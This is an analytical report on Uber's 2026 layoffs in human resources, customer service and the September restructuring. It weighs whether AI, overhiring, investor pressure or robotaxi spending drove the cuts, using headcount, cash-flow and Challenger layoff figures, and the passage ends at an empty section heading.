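Slower hiring could also have contributed to the June cuts, which included recruiting staff, because a company that hires fewer people needs fewer recruiters. Uber had also cut its recruiting team in 2023. AI was one of Uber's reasons for hiring less, so it may have led indirectly to some recruiters losing their jobs, even if no software took over their work. Uber did not say how many of the eliminated positions were in recruitment, so the size of this effect is hard to judge.

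### The July cut in customer service

On 22 July Uber cut 10% of the jobs in community operations, its customer-service team. The cut in human resources came earlier, though Fiano describes it as the later of the two.

Uber said it was cutting customer-service jobs to "simplify operations, strengthen in-person collaboration, and continue to embrace AI". According to Bloomberg, as cited in The Next Web's *Uber cuts 10% of customer-service jobs* (2026), this was the first time Uber had directly tied layoffs to using AI for efficiency. HCAMag's *Uber cuts 10% of customer service staff to ‘embrace’ AI* (2026) called AI efficiency the primary driver, while the Indian publication HRKatha reported that Uber had attributed the layoffs to broader operational efficiency, with AI enabling the change.

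The internal memo supports the second interpretation. Megha Yethadka, the vice-president in charge of the team, wrote that it had become "too complex and siloed" and had to be organised effectively before it could make full use of AI. "We cannot scale frontier technology on top of fragmented processes," she added. The trade publication CX Today also saw the cuts partly as preparation for automating the support operation.

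Uber's engineers had found that AI can fail when the information it needs is scattered. In one test Medisetty describes, an agent with a map of Uber's code and data answered a question correctly in 38 seconds, while the same model without the map searched for 20 minutes and got the answer wrong. This is a single example, chosen by Uber, and it concerns software rather than customer service, but it makes Yethadka's argument plausible. An agent handling a complaint would have a similar problem if the relevant records and rules were spread across several teams.

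Uber did not say which tasks AI had taken over from the people it laid off. Two weeks later, Khosrowshahi said that in English-speaking markets, an AI agent could now use Uber's mapping and GPS tools to reconstruct a trip, check the route and settle some fare disputes from start to finish. Uber also has an assistant that answers drivers' questions about their earnings. Some of those questions might otherwise have gone to customer service.

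These tools make it likely that AI replaces some work done by staff, but Uber did not say how many disputes the agent settled or whether the dismissed employees had handled them. On the August earnings call, Khosrowshahi said that cuts of about 10% to 20% in a few organisations, including customer service, had produced modest savings, according to CX Dive (2026). He said the investments in AI "should result in productivity gains", which is an expectation, not a measured result. The July cut is therefore best described as a reorganisation intended to help Uber use AI. There is only weak evidence that AI had already replaced the employees.

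The number of jobs lost is also unknown, because Uber does not disclose the size of its customer-service team. The 10% refers to that team, and neither Uber's statement nor the published parts of Yethadka's memo mention outsourced agents. If Uber also reduced outsourced support, AI may have replaced more work than the 10% suggests, but if Uber shifted work to contractors, people rather than software took over some of the lost jobs.

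## The restructuring of September 2026

Six weeks after the customer-service cut, Uber announced its largest layoffs since 2020. In his memo of 2 September, Khosrowshahi said the aims were to make Uber "simpler and faster" and to "create more capacity to invest in our future". He expected employees to ask why Uber was cutting jobs when business was so good. In the second quarter, revenue had grown 12% from a year earlier and adjusted EBITDA 33%, to $2.8 billion, according to the trade publication CFO Dive. He answered that years of growth had left Uber with too many layers, too much coordination and unclear responsibilities.

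He also wrote that the company had preferred "one big shift" to several small ones. Even so, this was Uber's third round of cuts in about three months.

### Fewer coordinators and larger teams

According to Khosrowshahi, employees had complained in internal surveys and conversations that too much work needed coordination between teams, that debates took too long and that it was unclear who could make decisions. Uber therefore cut jobs that consisted mainly of coordination and clarified the remaining coordinators' responsibilities. He did not list job titles, but a programme manager who tracks a project across several departments would be a typical example. He gave no survey results, and employees who complained about slow decisions did not necessarily want job cuts.

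Uber also gave many managers larger teams, which widened their span of control (the number of people who report directly to a manager). With wider spans, a company of the same size needs fewer layers. The table shows this for an imaginary company of 34,000 people in which every manager has the same span and each level fills up before the next one begins.

| | Span of 5 | Span of 8 |
|---|---|---|
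| People one level below the chief executive | 5 | 8 |
| Two levels below | 25 | 64 |
| Three levels below | 125 | 512 |
| Four levels below | 625 | 4,096 |
| Five levels below | 3,125 | 29,319 |
| Six levels below | 15,625 | none |
| Seven levels below | 14,469 | none |
| Managers, including the chief executive | about 6,800 | about 4,250 |

Everyone except the chief executive has one manager, so the number of managers is 33,999 divided by the span. A question from the lowest level passes through six managers before it reaches the chief executive if the span is 5, and through four if the span is 8.

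Real companies are less even than this, and Khosrowshahi did not disclose Uber's average span. He said the number of employees seven or more layers below him fell by 20%, and the number of micro-teams, whose managers have only one or two direct reports, fell by nearly 50%. Without the starting numbers, neither percentage can be converted into a number of people.

An Uber spokesperson gave a different 20% figure, saying the cuts would reduce the number of managers by 20%, according to Bloomberg's report carried in Deccan Chronicle, *Uber to Cut 3,300 Jobs Globally in Company Overhaul* (2026). Some of these managers would stay on as individual contributors, employees with nobody reporting to them. Uber did not disclose what share of its managers it was laying off.

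The spokesperson's figure and Khosrowshahi's measure different things, and both could be correct. A 20% fall in the number of employees far from the chief executive doesn't imply a similar fall in the number of managers. In the imaginary company, widening the average span from 5 to just over 5.1 would move a fifth of the people on the seventh level up to a higher one, while reducing the number of managers by only about 2%. Cutting managers by 20% would widen the span to 6.25 and empty the seventh level altogether.

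If Uber did cut its managers by 20% and its whole staff by 10%, the average number of people reporting to each manager would rise moderately, by 12.5%, for example from 8 to 9. The increase would be much larger for the managers who took over the micro-teams.

The manager figure also casts doubt on the claim in Gizmodo's *AI or Overhiring?* that the roughly 3,300 people losing their jobs were "primarily middle managers". If Uber's managers had an average of five direct reports, about 7,300 of its 36,600 employees would be managers, and a 20% cut would remove fewer than 1,500 of them. For managers to make up most of the 3,300, Uber would have needed more than 8,250 managers, or one for every 4.4 employees, and would have had to dismiss nearly all those it removed from management. That is possible in a company with many micro-teams, but most of the people who left probably managed nobody. KIRO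 7's *Uber to cut 10% of staff, including some jobs in Seattle* (2026) reported that the cuts affected both managers and non-managers.

Removing a layer of management does not in itself require layoffs. Suppose a director has three managers, each with two reports. If the three managers stop supervising and all nine people report to the director, one layer and three micro-teams disappear, but all ten people still have jobs. The company saves on salaries only if it pays the former managers less. The director also has less time for each person, since meeting every direct report for half an hour a week now takes four and a half hours instead of an hour and a half.

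Khosrowshahi's complaint about layers therefore explains Uber's new reporting lines better than it explains why the company needed 3,300 fewer people. To reduce its staff, Uber must also have decided that some of the work was unnecessary or that it would rather spend the money on something else, and the memo contains both reasons.

### Merged delivery and technology teams

The clearest case of unnecessary work was in Delivery, where Uber had three separate operations teams for restaurants, for retail such as groceries, and for Direct, which delivers orders that customers place with a business outside the Uber Eats app. Macdonald, the chief operating officer, decided to combine them into single teams at the global, regional and country levels.

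Under the old structure, a supermarket chain that sold through Uber Eats and used Uber's couriers for its own website's orders might have had to deal with two teams. Each of the three businesses also had its own profit-and-loss accounts. Moving money from restaurant promotions to groceries could require two leaders to agree, even if it would clearly help Uber as a whole. Khosrowshahi expected a single owner in each place to reduce overlap and allocate money more effectively.

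The number of jobs the merger removed is unknown. For example, if each of 30 countries had a separate head for each of the three teams, the merger could reduce 90 posts to 30. It would save less if the other two heads in each country stayed on under the remaining one.

Competition may also have been a reason for the merger. Reuters reported, in BNN Bloomberg's *Uber to lay off 10% of staff in biggest cuts since COVID* (2026), that DoorDash, Instacart and local delivery companies had been pressuring Uber Eats. Uber had turned to deals such as its $14.8 billion acquisition of Delivery Hero, a German delivery company, to build scale. A single delivery organisation would presumably be easier to combine with Delivery Hero's than three would, though Khosrowshahi did not mention this.

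In technology, Uber combined the engineering and science teams in Core Services, as they already were in Mobility and Delivery. Data scientists often design a model that engineers then build into an app, so putting both groups under one leader can save them from negotiating over priorities. Khosrowshahi did not say whether the merger cut any jobs.

### Hub offices and the end of most remote work

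Khosrowshahi also wanted to concentrate employees in fewer places. Global teams will be based mainly in New York and San Francisco, regional teams in regional hubs, local teams in country hubs and technology teams in technology hubs. Where possible, managers will work in the same place as their teams, particularly teams that include people early in their careers.

Uber asked the vast majority of its remote employees to move to an office. Only about 1% of its workforce of about 33,300, or roughly 330 people, will work remotely. Office staff still have to come in three days a week, and Khosrowshahi promised to keep enforcing the rule. The June cut in human resources had already ended remote work for most of that division.

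Remote employees who live within commuting distance of an office gain a commute, while those in cities without an office have to move or leave Uber. Khosrowshahi did not disclose how many people worked remotely, so it is hard to say how many faced that choice. Employees who resign instead of moving are not counted in Uber's layoff figures, so the workforce could eventually shrink by more than the announced 10%.

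Khosrowshahi justified these rules by citing the benefits of working together in person, but gave no figures for those benefits. The rules have little to do with management layers, since an employee in Denver and one in San Francisco can be the same number of levels below the chief executive.

Uber also cut jobs at its hubs, including its San Francisco headquarters and India, where it is building large new offices. HRKatha reported that the cuts in India came only months after Uber announced campuses in Bengaluru and Hyderabad with about 9,600 seats by the end of 2027. Some of those seats may replace desks in existing offices, so the figure is not a count of new jobs. The campuses fit a plan to bring more people together in fewer places. Uber described India as a key market and a regional hub for growth, according to Free Press Journal's *Uber To Cut About 10% Of Global Workforce*.

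### How many jobs Uber cut

Khosrowshahi wrote only that Uber would reduce its team by "about 10%". The usual figure of 3,300 jobs comes from news reports, and Gizmodo wrote that Uber had confirmed it. Some publications gave 3,400 instead. Mishra (2026) calculated that number in *Uber plans 10% workforce reduction as revenue and profit rise* by taking 10% of the 34,000 people Uber employed at the end of 2025.

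The 34,000 figure was eight months old when the restructuring was announced. Axios used a more recent count from a public filing, 36,600 as of 30 June 2026.

| | Using the count for 31 December 2025 | Using the count for 30 June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Employees before the cuts | 34,000 | 36,600 |
| Exactly 10% of them | 3,400 | 3,660 |
| 3,300 as a share of them | 9.7% | 9.0% |
| Employees left after 3,300 departures | 30,700 | 33,300 |

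Both shares can loosely be called "about 10%," but the remaining workforce differs by 2,600 people depending on the starting headcount. Uber added that many people in the first half of the year.

A third, lower figure is probably a mistake. The news aggregator AskFuzz, citing the Times of India, reported that the layoffs would leave Uber with "just under 30,000" employees. Uber would have to lose more than 4,000 people to reach that number from 34,000, or more than 6,600 from 36,600. The June and July cuts might explain part of the difference if one starts from the December count, but that calculation ignores everyone Uber hired after December.

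About 33,300 is therefore the best estimate, but it is rough. Uber may have hired people after June, and some of the employees it dismissed in July will have left after the June count. The final number of departures could also differ from 3,300, because Uber had not yet notified everyone on 2 September. In some countries it first had to follow a local legal process, which can include consulting employee representatives.

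The 10% is a share of everyone on Uber's payroll. Ruberry (2026), in *Uber to cut 10% of corporate roles in bid to get ‘faster’*, described it as 10% of the "global corporate workforce", which could be misread as head-office staff only. ABC7 San Francisco's *Uber announces over 3,000 layoffs amid $10B commitment to robotaxi partnerships* (2026) more plainly described the 3,300 jobs as salaried and "not independent contractor drivers' jobs".

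### Where the cuts fell

US law generally requires large employers to give 60 days' notice of a mass layoff and to inform the state, so the locations of some of the cuts are on record. Kadoa's *US Layoffs Tracker* (2026) lists 151 jobs at Uber's San Francisco headquarters. Money Talks News' *Uber Slashes Jobs in California After CEO Announces Staffing Cuts* (2026) reported another 137 at two addresses in Sunnyvale, and KIRO 7 reported about 100 in Seattle. In all three cities, the departures were due to begin or take effect on 2 November, two months after the announcement.

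Together these notices cover about 390 jobs, or 12% of the 3,300. They show that at least 288 of the jobs were in the San Francisco Bay Area, which was unclear on the day of the announcement. Some of the other 88% may also have been in the United States, because Uber has other American offices and the notice rules exempt many smaller layoffs.

Khosrowshahi did not describe any severance terms in his memo. Employees covered by the notices could expect to stay on the payroll until 2 November. He referred staff to follow-up messages from their leaders for details about their own teams.

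Uber also stopped operating in Nigeria and Uganda on the day of the memo. An article in the Lagos newspaper This Day, republished as allAfrica's *Nigeria* (2026), described the exit from Nigeria after 12 years as part of the global restructuring. Uber gave a narrower reason, a review of its business priorities and investment focus in Africa. It said it remained committed to its other Sub-Saharan markets, where it saw strong growth.

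Khosrowshahi mentioned neither country in the memo. The two exits fit his broader point about choosing where to put people and capital, but they have nothing to do with management layers. Drivers in both countries also lost their bookings through Uber, and the 3,300 layoffs do not include them.

### How investors reacted

Uber's shares rose about 2% before the market opened (Reuters, *Uber plans 10% workforce cut to trim management layers*). They closed at $76.45, up 1.61% (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Uber is cutting 3,300 jobs despite double-digit growth*).

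The rise suggests that investors mildly approved, but their reasons are unclear. They could have welcomed the savings whether Uber planned to spend them on robotaxis or AI, or keep them as profit. Other news and the wider market also affect share prices, and a change of this size is not unusual for a single day. The rise reversed only a small part of the stock's fall since the start of the year, which Reuters put at nearly 8% and linked to fears of robotaxi competition.

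### The company's explanation and the alternatives

Khosrowshahi's account of an overcomplicated company has reasonable support. A company that could halve its number of micro-teams probably had too many managers, and three delivery teams in the same country would almost inevitably duplicate some work. Three months earlier, Hazelbaker had also described overlapping responsibilities in human resources. However, both executives were defending their own decisions, and Uber published no figures on how long decisions took before the cuts. If Uber later shows that decision-making became faster, the case for the reorganisation will be stronger.

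Another possible explanation for the cuts is that Uber had hired too many people. Nusca wrote in Fortune that Khosrowshahi "need only look in the mirror" to understand how the workforce had grown so large since 2017. The company's recent hiring supports this explanation. Uber added about 2,600 employees in the first half of 2026 and announced 3,300 cuts two months later, so it had either misjudged how many people it needed or wanted different ones, perhaps engineers instead of coordinators.

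Khosrowshahi's record looks better over a longer period. Revenue per employee rose by more than half after the 2020 layoffs because revenue grew faster than staff numbers, although the comparison starts during the pandemic, when revenue was unusually low. Uber seems to have taken its growth into account when hiring.

Overhiring and excessive complexity are nearly the same explanation, because a company that recruits quickly tends to create new teams and promote people to run them, which adds layers of management. Nusca places more of the responsibility on the chief executive, while Khosrowshahi describes the layers as a side effect of success. Under either explanation, the layoffs would be a reorganisation.

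Nusca also suggested that Uber was under pressure from investors. Pershing Square, the fund run by the activist investor Bill Ackman, made Uber its largest holding in early 2025, when the shares cost about $75. They cost about $76 when Uber announced the cuts. In 2026, the shares had also done worse than the S&P 500 index and Lyft, Uber's main American rival.

A chief executive in that position has a clear reason to cut costs, and the sharp falls of July and August had made it more urgent. But the evidence is circumstantial, because Nusca cites no demand from Ackman for layoffs, only his earlier view that the market undervalued Uber. Investor pressure might explain the timing better than the choice of jobs, since Uber could have cut costs to please shareholders without merging its delivery teams or moving remote workers into offices.

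Others suspected that AI had contributed to the job cuts and that Khosrowshahi had left this out. Gizmodo pointed to Uber's overspent AI budget, its slower hiring and the growing share of its code written by AI agents. Employees in departments such as legal and marketing were also using AI more. Gizmodo compared Uber with Block, whose chief executive, Jack Dorsey, had written that AI tools made "smaller and flatter teams" possible.

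Dorsey's argument could apply to some of the jobs Uber cut. A coordinator may spend much of the week collecting progress reports, summarising meetings and chasing late work, and AI tools can help with all three. They might also handle enough of a manager's paperwork to let the manager supervise more people. But the facts Gizmodo cites mainly concern programming and recruitment, while Khosrowshahi described cuts in coordination and management. No public evidence shows that software took over the work of the people who left.

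Uber's behaviour also suggests that it was not hiding an AI motive. In June it had denied that AI was connected to the cuts in human resources, but in July it had openly linked the customer-service cut to AI. Having named AI as a reason only six weeks earlier, it had no obvious need to conceal it in September. The evidence that AI replaced the workers laid off in September is therefore weak. AI's cost is a somewhat more plausible factor, because the overspent AI budget gave Uber another reason to look for savings, but no executive connected these layoffs to AI spending.

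The remaining explanation is that Uber cut the jobs to make room for robotaxis. Reuters' first report described a restructuring meant to remove management layers, combine teams and reduce costs. By midday, the version on BNN Bloomberg's site opened by presenting the layoffs as a way to cope with the rise of robotaxis. Khosrowshahi's memo had not changed, so the new emphasis was Reuters' interpretation.

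Ruberry wrote that, according to Khosrowshahi, the savings would go into Uber's autonomous driving push. Khosrowshahi was much less specific in the memo, where he promised to reinvest the savings in "growth, innovation, and the capabilities that will matter most". In a separate passage about Uber's opportunities, he listed reaching hundreds of millions more people, investing in drivers, couriers and merchants, and building "the autonomous future". Self-driving cars are therefore one possible use of the savings among several, and he did not say how much they would get. He also told employees that Uber already had "significant financial capacity".

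## October 2026: do the layoffs pay for the robotaxis?

On 21 October, seven weeks after Uber announced the layoffs, Fiano argued in Global Finance, a magazine for corporate finance professionals, that the job cuts were helping to pay for self-driving cars. The idea had already appeared the day after the announcement, in the headline of Osmonbekov's Fortune article, which described Uber as making room for "its robotaxi future". Fiano extended it to how companies in general might finance automation.

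### The argument in Global Finance

Fiano notes that companies often cut a tenth of their staff because they are in trouble, but Uber was highly profitable and growing fast. Fiano concludes that this was not ordinary defensive cost-cutting and that the real reason must be one Uber has not formally stated. Uber was dismissing office staff while preparing to put up to $10 billion into autonomous vehicles over the next few years. From this timing, Fiano infers that layoffs are starting to look like "a funding mechanism for an automated future".

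Uber's own figure was "over $10 billion", so Fiano reported a minimum as a maximum. Some of the money is for advance orders of cars, and Uber won't pay it until years after the layoffs.

The article quotes three outsiders. Danielle LaFleur, an automation strategist and partner at TextBernie.me, makes the strongest claim. She calls the layoffs "a leading indicator, not an anomaly" and argues that a profitable, growing company cuts a tenth of its workforce to move investment from "a labor model built on human drivers" to autonomous infrastructure, not to save money. Serhii Nikolaichuk, a former Uber driver who founded The Capital Index, comments on the corporate layers that Uber targeted. Nataliia Rastehaieva, an independent coach, is more cautious. She thinks Uber may be an early example of technology and management decisions together reshaping work, but would not treat it as "proof of what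 AI will do to every company".

Fiano does not say that any of the three has seen Uber's budget. Nikolaichuk has first-hand experience as a driver, but that experience is of the app, not the company's finances. LaFleur argues from Uber's profits, and the premise is doubtful. A profitable company can cut staff because it thinks it has too many managers, or because its shareholders want higher profits. Saving and reallocating are also not alternatives, since a company has to save money before it can reallocate any.

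The timing is only weak evidence that the layoffs are paying for the robotaxis. Uber also announced its $14.8 billion purchase of Delivery Hero in July, and the timing fits equally well with the layoffs paying for that.

### Where Uber said the savings would go

In his memo, Khosrowshahi promised to reinvest the savings in "growth, innovation" and other capabilities, without earmarking any for self-driving cars. He was more specific about a week later at a Goldman Sachs technology conference. According to *Uber’s CEO says cutting 3,300 corporate jobs could help lower the price* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), he said Uber would reinvest the savings by "lowering prices, improving selection, and continuing to invest in our growth program".

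Self-driving cars are not on that list. The "growth program" might include them, but lower prices and a better selection are ordinary ways to win customers for rides and deliveries. Uber had described the savings from its June and July cuts in similar terms. On the August earnings call, Krishnamurthy said any savings let Uber reinvest in its marketplace and in value for customers and earners, according to the FactSet transcript.

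These statements are the most direct evidence of what Uber intended, and they count against Fiano's interpretation, but they are not conclusive. Khosrowshahi was speaking to investors, many of whom disliked the spending on autonomous vehicles, so he had a reason to talk about cheaper rides instead. Uber was also already using insurance savings to cut prices. If it would have made the same price cuts without the layoffs, the money saved by the layoffs was in effect available for something else.

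### How much the layoffs might save

Khosrowshahi's memo contains no estimate of the savings. *Uber Q3 gross bookings up 20% to $59.8B* (secwatch.observer, 2026), a summary of the filing that accompanied Uber's third-quarter results, lists no severance charge or savings figure either. The amounts below are therefore estimates.

Based on the 2020 layoffs, a starting estimate of the savings is about $150,000 a year per job, including savings from closed offices and abandoned projects. But many of the people who left in 2020 worked in customer support and recruiting, while the 2026 cuts included managers and technology staff, who usually cost more. The table therefore also includes results at $300,000 per job. Its severance figures assume a one-off payment equal to four months of each job's cost.

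| | At $150,000 a job | At $300,000 a job |
|---|---|---|
| Saving from 3,300 jobs in a full year | $0.5 billion | $1.0 billion |
| Saving over five years | $2.5 billion | $5.0 billion |
| Five-year saving as a share of $10 billion | 25% | 50% |
| One-off severance | $0.17 billion | $0.33 billion |

Even at the higher figure, five years of savings would cover only half of the planned robotaxi spending. The savings could still contribute substantially, so the funding argument is not obviously wrong.

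The cash saving would be smaller than it appears in the table. Uber pays employees partly in shares, which it expected to average roughly $55,000 per employee in 2026. If the $300,000 includes that much in shares, about $180 million of the $1.0 billion is not cash. Uber also expects to pay cash taxes of 10% to 15% of its profit over the next few years, and a lower payroll means more profit to tax. Share pay and taxes together would reduce the annual cash saving from $1.0 billion to roughly $0.7 billion. The saving would shrink further if Uber hired replacements, and it had added about 2,600 people in the six months before July.

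Uber handles about 300 million trips a week, including deliveries, or nearly 16 billion a year. Spread across those trips, a saving of $0.5 billion to $1.0 billion would lower the average price by three to six cents. Khosrowshahi could lower fares noticeably only by concentrating the money on a few cities or products.

One possible trace of severance in the third-quarter results is a wider gap between Uber's operating profit under standard accounting rules and its adjusted operating profit, which leaves out certain costs. In the second quarter, the standard figure was $1.9 billion and the adjusted figure was $2.1 billion, a gap of about $0.2 billion. In the third quarter, according to secwatch.observer, they were $1.4 billion and $2.3 billion, a gap of about $0.9 billion.

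Severance could explain part of the difference, because companies often leave restructuring costs out of their adjusted profit. It is unlikely to explain all of it, since severance would have to average more than $200,000 for each of the 3,300 people to total $0.7 billion. Legal costs can also create such a difference, and Fortune (2025) reported a $479 million charge for legal proceedings in the third quarter of 2025. Growth rates in the latest results imply that the difference was about $0.6 billion in that quarter, when Uber had announced no layoffs on this scale.

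The third quarter ended on 30 September, before the departures in San Francisco, Sunnyvale and Seattle were due to take effect. Its results could include much of the severance cost but very little of the savings from the job cuts.

### Other claims on Uber's cash

Uber's free cash flow was $10.1 billion in the year to June 2026. The layoffs would add 5% to 10% to that before taxes and severance. At the end of June, Uber also had $5.4 billion in cash and short-term investments and $12.5 billion in stakes in other companies, most of them publicly traded, according to the August remarks by Khosrowshahi and Krishnamurthy.

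Robotaxis are one of three large uses for this money, along with share buybacks and the purchase of Delivery Hero. Uber aims to spend about half of its free cash flow on buying back its own shares, and spent about $3.5 billion doing so in the first half of 2026. In the second quarter, it also put about $4 billion into building an economic interest of roughly 37% in Delivery Hero. It expects to complete the purchase in the second half of 2027, using existing funds and new debt.

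The table gives a rough estimate of whether Uber could afford all three without the layoffs. It assumes that free cash flow stays at $10.1 billion a year for five years, that Uber keeps to its buyback target and that it pays for everything itself.

| Five years without savings from the layoffs | Amount |
|---|---|
| Free cash flow | $50.5 billion |
| Half of it spent on buybacks | −$25.3 billion |
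| Autonomous vehicle plan | −$10.0 billion |
| Full price of Delivery Hero | −$14.8 billion |
| Left over | $0.4 billion |

Uber could therefore just about pay for the robotaxis, the buybacks and the acquisition without dismissing anyone, borrowing or growing. The calculation is conservative in some respects, because Uber's free cash flow has been rising, it had already spent about $4 billion on Delivery Hero, and it hopes outside investors will pay for many of the cars. But "over $10 billion" could mean much more than that, and Uber has other acquisitions and debts to pay for. An additional $2.5 billion to $5.0 billion over five years would be useful, even if Uber didn't need it to afford the plan.

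Uber will also have to pay most of the price of Delivery Hero at once, while its free cash flow arrives gradually. This is the strongest reason to think money could become tight, but Uber plans to borrow at that point. It expects its total debt to stay below twice a measure of its annual earnings and its credit rating to remain strong.

When Uber needed a large sum quickly in the second quarter of 2026, to buy into Delivery Hero, it postponed share buybacks. It bought back only $510 million of its own shares, down from about $3 billion in the first quarter. Krishnamurthy said Uber had "tactically pivoted" towards acquisitions. This freed about $2.5 billion in three months, as much as the layoffs might save in two and a half to five years. Uber's board had authorized another $16 billion of buybacks, but the company was not obliged to make them.

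Uber could therefore redirect far more money to robotaxis from its buybacks than from its payroll. Reducing buybacks has a drawback too, since shareholders expect them. Krishnamurthy told analysts in August that buybacks would return to a more normal level within months.

### Why the money is hard to trace

The salary that Uber no longer pays a programme manager stays in the same accounts as its ride fees and advertising income. Money is interchangeable, so when Uber later pays Lucid for a car, there is no fact about which of those dollars it used. The layoffs help pay for the robotaxis only in the loose sense in which they also help pay for Delivery Hero, the buybacks, AI coding tools and cheaper rides.

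Fiano's claim can be tested if it means that Uber would have spent less on autonomous vehicles, or spent the money later, if it had kept the 3,300 employees. The available evidence mostly suggests otherwise. Uber had announced most of its investments before September, it had other ways to pay for them, and its executives named other uses for the savings.

Uber announced the $10 billion plan four weeks before the layoffs, but the layoffs could still have influenced the size of the plan. A company usually prepares a restructuring this large for months, so Khosrowshahi could have approved the plan in August knowing that the savings were coming.

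An internal budget that made part of the robotaxi spending conditional on a smaller payroll would be strong evidence for Fiano's claim. So would a decision to delay an order for cars because the layoffs had saved less than expected. Evidence against the claim would include a board paper from early 2026 that approved the same investments with the old number of employees.

A public statement by an executive would also help answer the question. When Uber overspent on AI tools, Khosrowshahi and Krishnamurthy said that slower hiring would offset the cost. Neither said the same about the September layoffs and robotaxis, although analysts asked in August about both staff costs and the $10 billion. John Colantuoni of Jefferies asked how Uber decided between reinvesting such savings and keeping them as profit, and Krishnamurthy answered by talking about customers, drivers and couriers.

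### Payroll and robotaxis in Uber's accounts

A more plausible version of the funding argument is that Uber has enough cash for robotaxis but wants to protect its reported profit. Payroll and robotaxi spending affect profit differently.

Salaries are an operating cost, so once Uber has paid any severance, every dollar it cuts from salaries adds a dollar to its operating profit. Any loss from running robotaxis also lowers operating profit dollar for dollar.

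Buying shares in a self-driving company does not affect operating profit, because Uber is exchanging cash for an asset. Later changes in the value of its stakes affect net income but not operating profit. Across all its holdings, these changes added $1.6 billion before tax in the second quarter of 2026 and subtracted $476 million in the third.

When Uber buys a car for itself, it pays on delivery but spreads the cost over the years it uses the car, through a yearly charge called depreciation. A $75,000 car that lasts five years and is then worth nothing lowers operating profit by $15,000 a year. A promise to buy a car normally has no effect on profit until the car arrives.

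The table shows a hypothetical year in which Uber saves $495 million on payroll, buys $500 million of shares in a developer of self-driving software and buys 10,000 self-driving cars. Each car loses $10 a day before depreciation.

| | Effect on cash | Effect on operating profit |
|---|---|---|
| 3,300 fewer jobs at $150,000 each | +$495 million | +$495 million |
| Shares in a developer | −$500 million | none |
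| 10,000 cars at $75,000 each | −$750 million | −$150 million |
| Running losses | −$37 million | −$37 million |
| Total | −$792 million | +$308 million |

Uber would spend $792 million more than it saved that year, but its operating profit would rise by $308 million. The layoffs would save less than half of the cash Uber spent on the robotaxis, but more than twice what the robotaxis took off operating profit. In later years, each new batch of cars would add to the depreciation. A payroll saving of $495 million would offset the depreciation on 33,000 cars.

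Uber has a reason to care about this because it forecasts its adjusted earnings per share for investors every quarter. Those earnings were $0.81 in the second quarter, which implies about 2.1 billion shares. After tax at Uber's expected adjusted rate of about 23%, the layoffs would add roughly $0.18 to $0.36 per share over a full year, or 6% to 11% of four times the second-quarter figure. Investors would notice an increase that large, and it could partly offset robotaxi losses that might otherwise alarm them.

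This version fits Krishnamurthy's comment that the plan would affect profit only as more cars went into service. But it also means Uber had little need for the savings in 2026. Szumski (2026) reported in *Uber Earnings*, a note from the investment research firm Morningstar, that Uber expected to have 700 autonomous vehicles on its platform by the end of the year. Even if Uber owned all of them, which it does not, their depreciation at Lucid's price would be about $10 million a year.

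The connection could strengthen later. Szumski prefers partnerships in which other companies own the cars, but thinks Uber is more likely to have to finance vehicles and keep them on its own balance sheet because Waymo tends to enter new cities alone. Uber would then need more cash and would bear the depreciation itself. The savings from the layoffs might help it maintain its profit margin, but that would not show that it cut the jobs for that purpose.

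### Whether Uber is moving money away from drivers

Uber cut salaried staff, so LaFleur's description of a shift away from human drivers does not fit the people who lost their jobs. The layoffs might save $125 million to $250 million in a quarter, none of which would come from what drivers and couriers earn. The savings would equal at most 1% of the $25 billion that drivers and couriers earned in the second quarter.

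Uber handles more trips in Brazil than in any other country, but in the second quarter it did not have enough motorcycle drivers there because food-delivery companies were competing for them. In remarks published with Khosrowshahi, Krishnamurthy said Uber was shifting investment in Brazil "from consumer growth to driver growth". He expected the change to leave profit unaffected. This documented shift covers only one country and one type of vehicle, but it directs money towards drivers, the opposite of what LaFleur describes.

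LaFleur also writes as if Uber had a large investment in human drivers that it could redirect. Uber spends money on recruiting and bonuses for drivers, who bring their own cars. Most of the $10 billion is therefore new capital spending rather than money Uber used to spend on drivers. Khosrowshahi told analysts in August that autonomous vehicles accounted for less than 0.5% of Uber's trip volume, so the company still needed drivers for almost all its trips.

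The claim is more reasonable as a forecast. If robotaxis replace many drivers, money that would have gone to drivers will go to the cars' owners and operators instead. That shift will happen trip by trip and won't depend on how many managers Uber employs.

Some corporate employees support drivers, for example by answering their questions or running operations in a city. LaFleur would have a better case if Uber had concentrated its September cuts on those teams while expanding its autonomous vehicle teams. The memo doesn't break down the cuts by department, so it can't confirm whether that happened. The largest merger it describes was in Delivery, where robotaxis play almost no role.

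## Is Uber an early indicator of layoffs linked to AI?

Economists call a measure a leading indicator if it moves before the thing it predicts. For example, builders need permits before they start work, so a fall in building permits usually comes before a fall in construction. LaFleur, the automation strategist quoted by Fiano, applied the term to Uber's layoffs. It fits only if other companies cut jobs for the same reason as Uber, and most of them do so after Uber.

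LaFleur argues that most companies have so far added AI tools without changing their structure, whereas AI is changing how Uber is organised. She expects similar restructurings in "operations-heavy industries" as autonomous systems mature, a prediction specific enough to check, at least in part.

### How Challenger counts AI layoffs

Fiano's evidence for a wider trend is a monthly count of the job cuts that US-based employers announce. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a Chicago firm that helps laid-off employees find new jobs, compiles the count and sorts the cuts by the reason each employer gives, without checking whether the reason is true. The firm's *Challenger Report August 2026* (2026) lists 26 reasons, including restructuring, bankruptcy and a cattle shortage. The numbers for each reason add up exactly to the total, so Challenger counts each job under only one reason, even if the employer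 gave several.

Employers attributed more than 100,000 job cuts to AI in the first half of 2026. By the end of November the total was 142,393, or 21% of all announced cuts, according to Human Resources Director's *AI job cuts near 21,000, the highest monthly total since May* (2026). In the first 11 months of 2025, employers attributed 54,694 cuts to AI, less than 5% of a much larger number of announced cuts.

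The monthly figures are very uneven. Some of those below come from subtracting one of Challenger's running totals from the next.

| 2026 | All announced cuts | Attributed to AI | AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to March | 217,362 | 27,645 | 13% |
| April | 83,387 | 21,490 | 26% |
| May | 97,006 | 38,579 | 40% |
| June and July | 79,278 | 24,999 | 32% |
| August | 52,881 | 3,462 | 7% |
| September | 43,281 | 3,961 | 9% |
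| October | 43,994 | 1,265 | 3% |
| November | 75,321 | 20,992 | 28% |

Uber was not early if the pattern is companies blaming AI for layoffs. It announced its largest cuts in September, during a three-month lull and well after the peak in May. Employers first cited AI as a reason for cuts in 2023, and by the end of August 2026 they had attributed 188,000 cuts to it, 88% of the total of 214,218 reached by the end of November. *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), an article on the Chinese financial news site 中财网, lists Block, Snap and Atlassian among the technology companies that had announced large AI-related layoffs during the year.

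### What happened in the three months after Uber's cuts

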